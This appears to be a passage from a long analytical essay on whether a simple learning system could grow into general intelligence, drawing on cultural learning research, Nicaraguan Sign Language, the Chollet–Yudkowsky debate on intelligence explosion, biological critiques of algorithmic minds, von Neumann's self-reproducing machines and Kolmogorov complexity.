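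The example assumes that both groups are equally good at copying, which is a considerable ability in itself. Without it, a chimpanzee with ten friends wouldn't learn from them as a Butterfly does. For *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. On physical problems, which involved space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On social problems, such as learning from a demonstration or working out what someone intended, the children got 74% right and the apes about 35%. Henrich points out that in the tests of social learning, most of the children scored 100% and most of the apes scored zero.

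In Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*, Herrmann said the results contradicted the idea that humans differ from apes because their brains, which are three times as large, make them better at thinking in general. She favoured the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans evolved special social skills for learning from the people around them. But the children's brains were still growing. Older children also do far better than apes on physical problems, and a test at one age can't show how much of that later advantage comes from teaching and how much from growth. The apes also had to interpret the behaviour of another species, because the experimenters were human.

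### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

In November 2017, François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the Keras software for building neural networks, applied similar ideas to machines in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Nine days later, Yudkowsky quoted much of the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

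Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and other people. A gifted person 10,000 years ago might have known one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read, which would have limited what they could do with their brain. He thinks most human intelligence now lies outside the brain, such as in books, computers and mathematics. He argues that civilisation as a whole improves itself and will create superhuman AI, but that this AI could not build a better one by itself, just as one person could not.

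Chollet also cited feral children, who grow up without human care. He said they never develop human intelligence or learn a language properly afterwards. This evidence is weak because there have been few cases, some of the children were terribly abused, and some may have had disabilities from the start. A child with nobody to talk to also has little reason to invent a language.

Yudkowsky accepted that children need other people, but he argued that this doesn't show how much information those people supply. The visual cortex doesn't develop well without light, yet nobody concludes that light contains the instructions for seeing. Children have always grown up with light, so evolution had no reason to make vision develop without it. He suggested that if many of our ancestors had grown up in darkness, the retina might have evolved to send made-up shapes to the brain. Retinal waves seem to do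 something like this before the eyes open. Children have also always grown up around people, so evolution likewise had no reason to make them able to develop without people.

This is a good reply to the argument from feral children, but it works less well for advanced knowledge. A calculus teacher tells students how to do calculus, whereas light contains no instructions for seeing. Yudkowsky answered that civilisation had taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens". He compared civilisation to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge by playing against itself for three days. Karpathy objected to citing AlphaZero because Go is a simple, closed world, and that objection applies here too.

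Yudkowsky also doubted that groups are as powerful as Chollet implied. He cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online with help from four chess masters. The game suggests that adding more people doesn't always help much. But both sides had inherited the same chess theory, so the game can't show what Kasparov would have achieved without that theory.

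Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how quickly civilisation improves. Chollet thought that scientific progress was roughly linear, and that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years. In AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he explained that when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. Yudkowsky mostly agreed that recent science had progressed this way, which he blamed on bureaucracy, but replied that the world economy has grown exponentially. This disagreement matters more for predicting an intelligence explosion than for the strong claim, because steady linear progress has no upper limit either.

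### Nicaraguan Sign Language

Raising children without a language to see whether they invented one would be unethical, but something close to this happened by accident in Nicaragua. Before the 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other, and no shared sign language developed. In 1977 a school in Managua opened with 25 deaf students. By 1983 it and a vocational school for adolescents together had more than 400. The schoolchildren all had hearing parents, and none knew a deaf adult who signed. Their teachers had little success teaching them to lip-read and speak Spanish, but let them gesture to each other on the buses and in the school grounds.

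Deaf children in hearing families often develop homesigns, which are gestures for communicating at home. The students in Managua used homesigns and common gestures to develop a simple sign language together. New students arrived every year, learned it from the older ones and changed it.

In *Children Creating Language*, Senghas and Coppola (2001) investigated who was responsible for the changes. They studied spatial modulations, in which a signer makes a sign towards a particular place instead of straight in front of the chest. For example, signing both "see" and "pay" towards the left can mean that someone saw a man and paid the same man. Spoken languages don't have spatial modulations, so the children couldn't have learned them from Spanish.

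Twenty-four signers watched a two-minute cartoon and then told the story to another deaf person. Thirteen had joined the signing community by 1983, and the other eleven had joined later and learned from people like the first thirteen. If the later group used a grammatical device more than the earlier group did, its members must have gone beyond what they had seen.

The later group directed signs to particular places to refer back to the same person or thing 0.88 times per verb, compared with 0.63 in the earlier group. They didn't direct signs this way more often for other purposes. The increase appeared only among people who had joined by the age of 10. The later group also signed faster, at 234 meaningful units a minute compared with 194, despite averaging 8 years of experience against the earlier group's 14. Incomplete learning is therefore unlikely to explain the differences. But the study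 was small, with only eight people in each comparison within an age group.

Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children creating core properties of language*, studied another change with 30 signers, all of whom had started by the age of six. They looked at descriptions of movements such as rolling down a hill. Rolling is the manner of the movement, and going down is its path. A person can show both with one gesture, by making a rolling motion while moving the hand downwards. Languages usually separate them, as English does with "rolling" and "down". The researchers compared the signers with ten hearing Nicaraguans, whose gestures they recorded while they spoke Spanish:

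| Group | Descriptions showing manner and path at once | Descriptions showing them one after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing speakers' gestures | 100% | 0% |
| Signers who joined before 1984 | 73% | 27% |
| Signers who joined in 1984–1993 | 32% | 78% |
| Signers who joined after 1993 | 38% | 73% |

Some descriptions did both, so a row can add up to more than 100%. The first children sometimes separated manner from path, although the gestures around them never did. The next group usually separated them, and so did the third.

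Separating the two introduced an ambiguity, because "roll, descend" could also mean that someone rolled and then went down. Signers in all three groups sometimes avoided this by repeating the first sign, as in "roll, descend, roll". They could also put the whole pattern inside a longer one, such as "waddle, roll, descend, roll, waddle". The hearing speakers never gestured like this. Nesting patterns lets people express an unlimited number of meanings with a limited number of signs.

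### Why both sides can use the Nicaraguan case

People who locate intelligence in the learner can point out that the children created grammar nobody had shown them, and that the change took less than twenty years. Senghas and colleagues argue that their results contradict theories in which these features of language come only from culture and not from the learning mechanism.

Supporters of the cultural view can reply that no individual child created the language. The people who started it as children had each other for company, but as adults they still sign less systematically than later groups do, so company during one childhood wasn't enough. Senghas and Coppola suggest that people may be able to create grammar only when they are young, and that one childhood is too short to finish a language. A series of groups can finish one because each new group starts with what the last one left.

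Deaf children who grow up without a signing community put their gestures in a regular order that their mothers' gestures lack, so a single child can add some structure. But these gesture systems, called homesigns, aren't full languages, and in Nicaragua they varied widely from one person to another. Senghas and Coppola knew of no case of anyone producing a complete language alone. Understanding number seems to depend on other people too. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported that adult homesigners in Nicaragua, who had jobs and handled money, didn't reliably hold up the right number of fingers for groups of more than three objects.

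A shared language may also change how people think. Jennie Pyers and Senghas reported in 2009 that the older Nicaraguan signers had few signs for mental states and were worse than the younger ones at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. Two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs and did better on the test. The study was small, but it suggests that adults with healthy brains lacked this ability because their language was new.

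The children's ability to create grammar may itself have come partly from culture. Senghas and colleagues speculate that once ancient languages had separate parts, children who were good at finding and combining those parts learned faster and had an advantage. Evolution could then have made this way of learning innate, as in the Baldwin effect. So modern children may not be a good guide to what the first people with any language could do.

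### The scientific community as an open-ended learner

Hall used the power of groups to argue for unlimited self-improvement ten years before Chollet used it to argue against an intelligence explosion. Individual scientists absorb knowledge slowly and can remember only so much, but a scientific community can keep learning after its members die. It can also overcome assumptions that come naturally to people, such as our inborn sense of up, down and solid ground, which had to give way to Newtonian physics and planets moving through space. Hall saw no upper limit on what science could learn in the long run. He concluded that science was at least one real example of universality, the ability to improve without limit, and thought that evolution might be another.

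The example also gave Hall a partial answer to the problem of inductive bias. A person with the wrong bias may never escape it, but a community contains people with different biases, so it can try many until one suits the problem. He mentions Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift went against the geology of his time. If everyone had shared the orthodox assumptions, nobody would have proposed it.

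Hall then reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with human-level intelligence, they could build one that works like the scientific community. It would need enough members, each as capable as a research scientist. He therefore expected self-improvement to take off more slowly than some people feared.

Copying a program is easy, but identical copies would start with the same biases, which would remove the advantage Hall described. The copies might become different through experience, as people do. Byrnes describes humanity as 8 billion copies of basically one brain design, and those copies have included both Wegener and his critics. No one knows how much variety machines would need.

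Hall's example, modern science, is also only about four centuries old, which isn't long enough to show that it has no ceiling. Whether it supports the strong claim also depends on what counts as a community's learning machinery. Science has improved its machinery many times if instruments, journals and statistical methods count, but if only brains count, it is an example of what Yudkowsky calls weak self-improvement.

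### Whether the right algorithm would need teachers

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argued that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't discovered yet, and gave the human cortex as an existence proof. He wrote that simulations based on a complete theory of the cortex could do everything a real cortex can, including inventing new scientific paradigms and running billion-dollar companies.

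A commenter objected that even a perfect simulation might do none of this without the right upbringing, because a human brain needs about 5 to 15 years of training, much of it by adults. Byrnes replied that the right environment shouldn't be hard to provide, because bright, energetic children with a library or the internet will teach themselves mathematics or programming and email an expert if they get stuck. The commenter answered that he knew of brilliant people with little schooling, but none who were feral children. He said the children Byrnes described have already learned language and many other skills by imitating adults, and that the books they read are other people's work.

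Byrnes then changed "would" to "could" in his post and agreed that a programmer would have to supply a suitable environment. He guessed that a minimal environment might let the system practise tasks such as stacking blocks and give it free access to the internet, especially YouTube. This setup would be easy to arrange, but it would give the system a huge amount of human culture.

Byrnes was referring to humanity as a whole when he argued that intelligence doesn't ultimately depend on teachers. If humans were like current AI systems, he wrote, we would have needed some non-human intelligence, perhaps angels, to assign us tasks and keep our projects on track. We had no such help, yet people with the same basic brain design invented farming, science and computers. The commenter replied that language probably took centuries or millennia to develop, so an algorithm capable of inventing it might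 need just as long. Byrnes cited Nicaraguan Sign Language as evidence that a group of children could invent a language much faster.

The commenter is right about any one learner, but Byrnes is right that the first teachers must have learned without a teacher. They disagree mainly about how quickly a group could develop without inherited culture. The case of the Nicaraguan children suggests that grammar can develop quickly, but it doesn't show how quickly a group could develop science, which took far longer. The children also grew up in a society that already had farms, schools and buses.

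### What the seed would have to include

If the cultural view is right, the seed must contain the means to learn from others. In humans, these include an interest in other people and the ability to copy what they do and work out what they mean. A machine might need equivalents, though it could perhaps copy another machine's knowledge directly. What else it would need depends on whether it has access to human culture.

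A machine that can read human books doesn't have to reinvent what is in them, so its seed could be fairly simple. The middle claim allows this because it refers to a suitable world. But such a machine, like a language model trained on human text, wouldn't have bootstrapped itself the way humanity did, because people had already worked out most of what it learned.

Without human culture, the seed would have to start a whole population. The members would need reasons to communicate, some way to store knowledge that outlasts any individual, and a world in which they could test their ideas. The Nicaraguan evidence suggests that they would also need a supply of new learners, or members that keep learning as flexibly as children. Starting a population adds little to the length of the seed, because an instruction to make a million copies takes only about 20 bits more than an instruction to make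 one.

The main extra requirement is computation. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, judged in 2020 that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match a human brain. At that rate, 32 years of life takes about 10^24 operations. Roughly 10^11 people have ever lived, so rerunning all their thinking would take about 10^35. That is a millionth of Cotra's estimate for evolution, but 200 million times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Most of those people probably added little to the knowledge they inherited, so a well-designed population might need far less. But the total leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for them to live in, and it assumes that the first members already have modern human brains.

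## The view that living things differ from machines in ways that break the analogy

Some biologists and philosophers dispute the third premise of the argument from biology, which is that an artificial system could reproduce whatever matters in making a mind. People who trace human intelligence to the brain, the genome, evolution or culture can all accept that premise. Some critics of the premise think organisms do something that no algorithm (any procedure a computer could carry out) can do. Others think machines could have general intelligence, but only if engineers build them much more like living things.

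### Uses that nobody can list in advance

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that algorithms can't have full general intelligence because they can't discover new affordances. An affordance is something the environment offers an agent, for good or ill, such as a step that can be climbed or a locked door that blocks entry.

Their main example is an engine block. Its makers meant it to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a wine rack, with bottles in the cylinder bores. Someone could even crack coconuts on its corners. The argument goes as follows:

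1. General intelligence includes improvising, which means finding new uses for things to suit one's goals.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance, because they depend on the user's goals, abilities and surroundings, which keep changing.
3. Nobody can deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block holds down paper doesn't tell you that it cracks coconuts.
4. An algorithm starts with a fixed set of categories and rules, and it can find only what follows from them.
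5. An algorithm therefore can't find a truly new use.
6. Organisms can, so they do something that no algorithm can do.

Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to a set of Lego bricks. The bricks can form a huge number of structures, but the rules for how they fit together limit which ones. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can join and cut the bricks in ways that these rules don't cover.

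Some proponents of this view don't think machine learning solves the problem. A neural network can find patterns that nobody specified, but its designers decide which data it receives and what counts as success. These proponents also deny that giving the program a robot body would help, because the robot would still have to work out which of its many sensations matter.

### Self-production and self-chosen goals

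Roli and colleagues think organisms can do better because they make themselves. Enzymes in a living cell speed up chemical reactions. Some of those reactions make the materials for new enzymes, and others maintain the membrane that holds the cell together. Each part depends on other parts to produce or maintain it. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it doesn't make its own parts.

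Self-production is supposed to explain where goals come from. A cell that stops maintaining itself dies, so some things are good for it and others are bad. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that every organism has at least one goal that nobody gave it, which is to stay alive. A bacterium pursues this goal when it swims towards sugar or away from a toxin. It doesn't know what it is doing, but it has inherited habits that kept its ancestors alive. A program, by contrast, has nothing at stake, and somebody has to start it and give it a target. Jaeger draws a similar contrast in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023).

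This account of goals has a weakness. Evolution gave the bacterium its preference for sugar, so the bacterium didn't choose its goal any more than a program does. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the goal is still the bacterium's own because it serves the bacterium's continued existence. But a system might learn physics, languages and trades without caring whether it survives. Roli and colleagues include setting one's own goals in their definition of general intelligence, but the argument from biology requires only a general-purpose learner, regardless of who chooses what it works on.

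### Why relevance might not be computation

Jaeger and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can determine what is relevant. An animal lives in a world with no definite number of features that might matter. Before it can solve a problem, it has to pick out the few that matter. An algorithm could treat this as another search problem, but then it would need a set of features to search through. Choosing that set would be a further problem of the same kind, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't avoid this, because the animal must first recognise which rule suits its situation.

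Something other than an algorithm must therefore turn a vague situation into a definite problem. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization, and think it happens through the constant interaction of an organism's goals, actions and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). When an animal acts, it changes its affordances, which may lead it to change its goals and act differently.

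But animals would face the same endless regress unless something stopped it. According to Jaeger and colleagues, trial and error over countless generations has already settled what bacteria notice. A program could also start with settings found by an earlier search, as in the genomic bottleneck experiments, so it wouldn't have to work out what was relevant from scratch. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that evolution keeps creating possibilities nobody could have specified beforehand, and that a program can't leave the space of possibilities its programmers gave it. This reply depends on the claim about unlisted uses, so the regress adds little to the case against algorithms.

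Roli and colleagues find further support in the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no algorithmic model can completely capture a self-producing system. They compare this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. However, they report that other researchers have modelled Rosen's diagram of a living system on a computer. They also accept that someone can always extend a model to cover a behaviour it had missed, but argue that this process would never end. Even if they are right, a finite model might still capture everything that general intelligence requires.

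### Whether search can find an unlisted use

Roli and colleagues consider a robot that has to open coconuts. Its only tool is an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. They grant that the robot might bump into the block at random and discover that it is hard and sharp. But it wouldn't know that this was more useful than discovering that the block moves to the left when pushed. If success takes several steps, the robot has no way to know that it is getting closer. They conclude that it could succeed only by luck, after an unknown amount of time.

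If a random search would eventually find the use, as this concession allows, then an algorithm can in principle find a use that nobody listed. The remaining objection is that the search would be far too slow.

A robot could also do better than random movement. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) treats affordances as something an agent has to learn, by building a model that predicts how its actions will change the world. A robot with a good enough model could try out actions in it before moving. The model would have to represent weight, hardness and shape, but it wouldn't need a list of uses for each object. It might predict that a coconut will break on the corner of an engine block even if nobody had told it about nutcrackers.

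Roli and colleagues would say that this use isn't new, because it already followed from the model. By that standard, a human discovery is new only if it doesn't follow from how the person's brain works and what they already knew, saw and tried. They describe mathematical insights as discoveries of this kind, and quote Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around dark rooms until he found the light switch. His comparison describes what discovery feels like, but it doesn't show that the brain processes behind it are not computable.

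The search reply assumes that the robot's model is detailed enough to include whatever makes the new use work, and that the search has enough guidance to finish in a reasonable time. Engineers would have to show that both assumptions hold for the wide range of problems that people handle. But someone who claims that no algorithm could ever succeed has to rule out all possible models and searches, and the coconut example doesn't do that.

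The claim that some behaviour of organisms is not computable also has a mathematical problem. A person lives for a limited time, and their senses can distinguish only a limited number of signals. In principle, someone could list every possible history of signals and the person's response to each, or the probability of each response if chance affects them. The list would be far too long to write out, but it would be finite, and a computer can look up an entry in any finite list. So a program exists that would reproduce the person's lifetime behaviour, though nobody could write it and looking up answers is hardly intelligence. Defenders of the claim therefore need to show something special about how people produce their behaviour, since the behaviour alone can't support the claim.

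### Simulating an organism

The most general reply comes from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one to any chosen accuracy, though often far more slowly. In a 2012 essay, Deutsch concluded that artificial general intelligence must be possible, because a brain is a physical system. He didn't think it was close, because he believed researchers still needed a philosophical breakthrough about how minds create new explanations.

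Chalmers made a similar argument about brain emulation, or copying a brain's workings in software. He reasoned that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that if they do, there will be AI. An emulation wouldn't need a list of affordances, because its simulated neurons would do whatever real neurons do when someone with an engine block and a coconut works out how to open the coconut.

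Small errors in the simulation would grow, so it would soon stop matching the particular person it came from. This doesn't matter much for intelligence, because the simulation only has to behave like some possible person. Identical twins also become different people, and both can learn physics.

Both versions assume that computers can simulate the physics of the brain closely enough. Jaeger and colleagues reject Deutsch's principle, partly because physical processes don't obviously happen in separate steps, as a computer's do. They also say that accepting it means confusing a model with the thing modelled. Yet they accept that computers can approximate living things, and say their account requires no new forces or laws of physics. These positions are hard to reconcile with the claim that algorithms can't match organisms. If known physics covers everything in a brain, and a computer can simulate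 that physics as closely as necessary, it is unclear what the computer would leave out.

Roli and colleagues answer that physical laws allow many outcomes, and that the organisation of a living thing limits which of them happen. An enzyme, for example, changes the speed of a reaction without breaking any law of chemistry. But an enzyme consists of atoms, so a detailed enough simulation would include its effects. The mathematician Roger Penrose, whom they cite on mathematical insight, was more consistent. He also thought that human understanding goes beyond computation, and he accepted that this would require undiscovered physics.

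This reply doesn't refute what Jaeger and colleagues say about explanation. Even a scientist with a perfect simulation of a crow might not know why the crow bent a wire or what counted as a hook for it, and might need to talk about goals and affordances to explain that. But the simulated crow could bend the wire without anyone having an explanation.

Another objection is that a simulated mind only mimics intelligence, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. This is a serious objection if the question is whether the simulation is conscious or has purposes of its own. It is weaker for abilities, because a simulated mathematician who finds a proof has found a real proof. Roli and colleagues admit that it may be impossible to tell a true agent from a sophisticated imitation by observation. They prefer their account because it also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves.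 But if no test could distinguish the two, the imitation would have to be able to learn whatever the agent can.

Roli and colleagues make a narrower claim, that a program's outputs depend entirely on its inputs and never on the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the forum discussion *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objected that a language model stores the results of its training in gigabytes of weights, and thought the phrase about history was just an obscure way of saying memory. This objection answers the claim as worded, but not the complaint that engineers chose what the training rewarded.

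### Five principles for building machines more like organisms

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, also think that biology has abilities that current AI mostly lacks, but they don't say that machines can never have them. They start from a definition of intelligence that they attribute to the psychologist William James: reaching a fixed goal by varying the means. They add that intelligence should also be able to grow to take on new problems and goals. A bacterium's goals concern the sugar around it now, while a person might try to stabilise world food prices over the next century.

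They propose five design principles:

| Principle | How organisms use it | What most AI does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | They must find food and make decisions to stay alive | People choose the data, tasks and rewards |
| Self-assembly from active parts | Cells that sense and act for themselves build a body together | A central program controls passive hardware |
| Continuous rebuilding | They replace worn-out parts and reconstruct memories when recalling them | The design stays fixed, and new learning can erase old skills |
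| Use of physical constraints | Gravity and the shape of the legs do some of the work of walking | Few systems build physical laws into their design |
| Signalling throughout the system | Signals between cells guide them towards a body-wide plan | Connections and learning rules are mostly fixed |

Pezzulo and Levin support these principles with examples from development. In one, researchers produced frog tadpoles with eyes on their tails, where their ancestors had never evolved to use them. The nerves from these eyes grew to the spinal cord instead of the brain, but the tadpoles could still learn tasks that required vision.

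Another example is the tiny tubes in a newt's kidney, which keep their form even when the cells make them by a different method. In cross-section, eight to ten cells normally form the wall of each tube. If researchers give newt cells extra copies of the genome, the cells get bigger, and fewer of them make a tube of the same size. When the cells are enormous, one cell bends around itself and leaves a hole in the middle.

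Flatworms can also adapt to a problem their ancestors probably never met. Barium, which blocks channels their cells need, destroys their heads. The worms then grow new heads that work in barium, after changing the activity of only a handful of genes out of tens of thousands. When researchers graft a salamander's tail onto its side, the tail slowly turns into a limb, and cells from its tip become fingers. Pezzulo and Levin infer that the body as a whole has a target shape and that signals between cells, including electrical ones, steer the cells towards it.

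These examples show that living things don't follow a rigid plan, but they are weaker evidence about general intelligence. The tadpoles may show, as the rewired ferrets do, that a nervous system can learn from signals that arrive by an unusual route. Reaching one familiar result in several ways, as a newt's cells do, is very different from learning physics. James's definition counts both abilities as intelligence, so it can't show that the first is necessary for the second. Pezzulo and Levin themselves say that simple sorting programs may meet the definition if they can work around defects.

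Pezzulo and Levin also acknowledge that AI is already moving in this direction. Some systems choose what to learn from, practise against themselves or build models of the physical world. But they think autonomy has to be part of training from the start and is hard to add later. They don't report an experiment that compares machines built on their five principles with ordinary ones, so nobody knows which principles matter most. Levin's lab also has a financial interest in the approach through a research agreement with Astonishing Labs, a company that wants to work on AI inspired by biology beyond the brain.

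Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, takes a similar idea further and proposes growing intelligence from a population of self-maintaining software units. The units would compete for limited computational energy, and those that used it well would survive and vary. They would not be scored on pleasing humans. Zare predicts that specialised roles, reasoning by analogy and curiosity would appear by themselves. The proposal is theoretical, and a designer would still have to write the rule for how units gain and lose energy. Jaeger and colleagues would presumably also object that such units only imitate self-production, since they run on a computer that somebody else built and maintains.

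### Growth as a way of unfolding information

In *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021), the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger gives a different reason for making AI more like biology. He agrees that the genome is too small to describe the brain's wiring, and argues that the missing detail comes from growth. Genes affect how cells behave, which changes the conditions in which other genes act, so each stage of development sets up the next. A scientist who had the whole genome still couldn't read the finished brain from it, and would have to let the process run to get the result.

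Hiesinger illustrates this with Rule 110, a procedure for colouring rows of squares black or white. Each row determines the one below it. A white square turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black square stays black unless both its neighbours are black. The rule takes eight bits to write down, one for each possible combination of three squares, but it can produce patterns so complicated that nobody knows a general way to predict a distant row without working out the rows in between.

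In one sense, the pattern Rule 110 produces contains hardly any more information than the rule does. Anyone with the rule, the first row and the number of steps can reproduce the pattern exactly. Growth can therefore use time and energy to turn a short description into a detailed structure without adding information from outside. A real embryo differs from Rule 110 because chance also affects how it develops.

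Most AI engineers skip this stage. They design a network, usually give it random connections, and then train it. Hiesinger thinks this leaves out part of how biological brains become intelligent, and that there may be no way to produce a human-like mind without growth. If he is right, an artificial seed could be small, but it would need a long period of development before ordinary learning could do much.

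The obvious reply is that Rule 110 itself runs on a computer. If growth follows rules, a computer can simulate it too, although without a shortcut the simulation has to go through every step. This reply assumes that engineers can find the rules and leave out most of the chemistry, since simulating all of it could be impractical. But they would need to grow a successful network only once, because they could then copy it, whereas every human brain has to grow separately.

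Growth may not be the only way to produce wiring from a small description. In the experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues, the small network generated each connection directly, without working through earlier stages. So some useful wiring doesn't have to grow step by step, though a network that recognises digits is much simpler than a brain. Hiesinger would need to show that general intelligence requires wiring that only growth can produce, and someone who wants to skip growth would need evidence that direct methods still work for much more general abilities.

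### Possibility in principle and present methods

The claim that organisms do something no algorithm can do is the only one that would rule out general intelligence in a program in principle. Roli and colleagues make this claim but don't extend it to every artificial system, because they leave open the possibility of building robots from living cells. Such a robot might satisfy the weak claim, although the cells' abilities would come from evolution. To rule out programs, Roli and colleagues would have to identify something in a brain that is both necessary for general intelligence and impossible to compute, and they haven't done so.

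Hiesinger, Pezzulo and Levin claim only that present methods are not enough. Their case would be stronger if they could show that growth or self-maintenance is necessary for intelligence and doesn't just accompany it in animals. Birds grow from eggs and can heal damaged wings, but aeroplanes fly without doing either. Equally, human intelligence doesn't prove that ordinary training will be enough, because humans also had growth and bodies.

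How much the simulation reply supports the argument from biology depends on what is simulated. A copy of an adult brain would establish only the weak claim, as would Turing's handwritten adult mind. To support the middle claim, the simulation would have to start with a fertilised egg and provide a womb, a body, a world and other people. If physics is computable, nothing known rules this out, and the seed would still be far simpler than an adult mind. But the result would be another human, with human limits, so it would not support the strong claim.

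## Whether a system can become more capable than what it started from

Even if a computer could simulate everything in a growing brain, there might be a logical or mathematical reason why a simple system can't become much more capable than it was at the start. People have proposed reasons based on complexity, information, concepts and the time learning takes. But children start simple and become general-purpose learners, so any of these arguments that implies this is impossible must contain a mistake.

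### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

*Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), published after the mathematician John von Neumann's death and including lectures he gave in December 1949, describes two ideas that both seem obvious but contradict each other. Living things produce others as complicated as themselves, and their distant ancestors were much simpler. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, plus rules for doing the work. If so, each generation of machines should be less complicated than the one before. By "complication" von Neumann meant a system's ability to do difficult things, regardless of how intricate its structure was.

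He resolved the contradiction by designing a machine on paper. It floats among an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts, such as girders, switches and muscles that contract. It has three units and a description:

- the constructor, A, which reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts;
- the copier, B, which duplicates any description;
- the controller, C, which switches the other two on and off;
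- φ(X), a description of a machine X in binary code, in the form of a chain of girders with a side piece for each 1 and none for each 0.

To reproduce, the machine needs a description of its own three units, φ(A + B + C). In a version that leaves the parent intact, it works as follows:

1. The controller has the copier turn the description into three copies.
2. The constructor builds a new A, B and C, using up one copy as it goes.
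3. The controller attaches another copy to the new machine and cuts it loose. The parent keeps the third.

The constructor follows the description as instructions, while the copier duplicates it as data without interpreting it. The description therefore doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would need to include a further description, and so on without end. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, using the description in both ways is the key to avoiding this paradox.

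The parent can also build something more capable than itself. Let D be any extra device, such as a calculator. If the parent carries a description that includes D, then:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D)

The offspring can calculate, although the parent couldn't. A random change to the part of the description that covers D produces a modified device, which later generations inherit. A change to the part that covers A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile.

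Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones, and that this growth can become explosive. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but said he had no good estimate. Copying alone doesn't require such complexity, since crystals also grow by repeating their structure, but he was interested in machines that could pass on mutations. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* describes a later proof of a similar result, using a measure called generation rank. Offspring usually have a lower rank than their parent, but they don't have to if the parent's rank is high enough.

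Von Neumann moved his design for a self-copying machine from floating parts to a grid of squares, but he never finished the detailed version. According to Nautilus' *Is Life a Form of Computation*, a machine of the kind he predicted first ran on a computer in 1994.

### The match with DNA and what it leaves open

Living cells use a similar arrangement. Some enzymes copy DNA without interpreting it, and other machinery in the cell builds proteins from its instructions. When a cell divides, each new cell gets a copy of the DNA and some of the machinery. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger missed this division of labour in 1944, when he wrote that chromosomes were the architect's plan and the builder's craft in one. In an interview with Web of Stories, the biologist Sydney Brenner said this was wrong because chromosomes contain only a description of the means to carry out the plan. He thought that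 von Neumann's theory and Watson and Crick's work had coincided in about 1953 without anyone connecting them.

Von Neumann's design disproves the general claim that a machine must be more complicated than anything it builds. That claim would also have ruled out a child who is cleverer than both parents. But the design doesn't explain where better descriptions come from. The constructor can build something only if it has a description of it, and von Neumann accepted that the description is as complex as the thing described. For example, somebody would have to describe a physicist's brain before the constructor could build one.

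Random changes and selection could supply better descriptions, but that process is an outer loop. Von Neumann listed evolution as a separate question and thought answering it would require a clearer idea of what makes one machine more efficient than another. Hall suggested that the mind might contain a "concept constructor" that could build new concepts as generally as von Neumann's constructor builds machines. This is only an analogy, because nobody has designed a concept constructor.

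### The information bound

In one sense, the offspring with the calculator is no more complex than its parent, because the parent already carried a full description of the calculator. A more general argument uses Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have a low K because a short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million because they can't be described much more briefly than by listing them.

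If a program p takes an input e and prints x, then:

K(x) ≤ |p| + |e| + O(1)

Here |p| and |e| are the lengths in bits of the program and the input, each encoded so that a computer can tell where it ends. O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on either. The bound holds because p and e, together with a fixed instruction to run p on e, form a program that prints x, and the shortest program for x can't be longer than that one.

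If a program improves itself without any input, its Kolmogorov complexity (K) can't rise above its original length plus a constant. That limit doesn't rule out gains in ability, because K doesn't measure ability.

In Connect Four, two players drop discs into a grid and try to get four in a row. The game has about 4.5 trillion possible positions. Suppose a program of 2,000 bytes, or 16,000 bits, contains the rules and creates a table with a score for every position. It starts by scoring every unfinished position as a draw. Then it plays against itself, sometimes moving at random and otherwise making the move with the best score. Whenever it reaches a position, it replaces that position's score with the best score the player can reach in one move. Finished games have known scores, so correct scores gradually spread back from the ends of games to the beginning. Discs never leave the board, so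 no position can come up twice in one game. If the random moves keep reaching every position, all the scores will eventually be right and the program will play perfectly.

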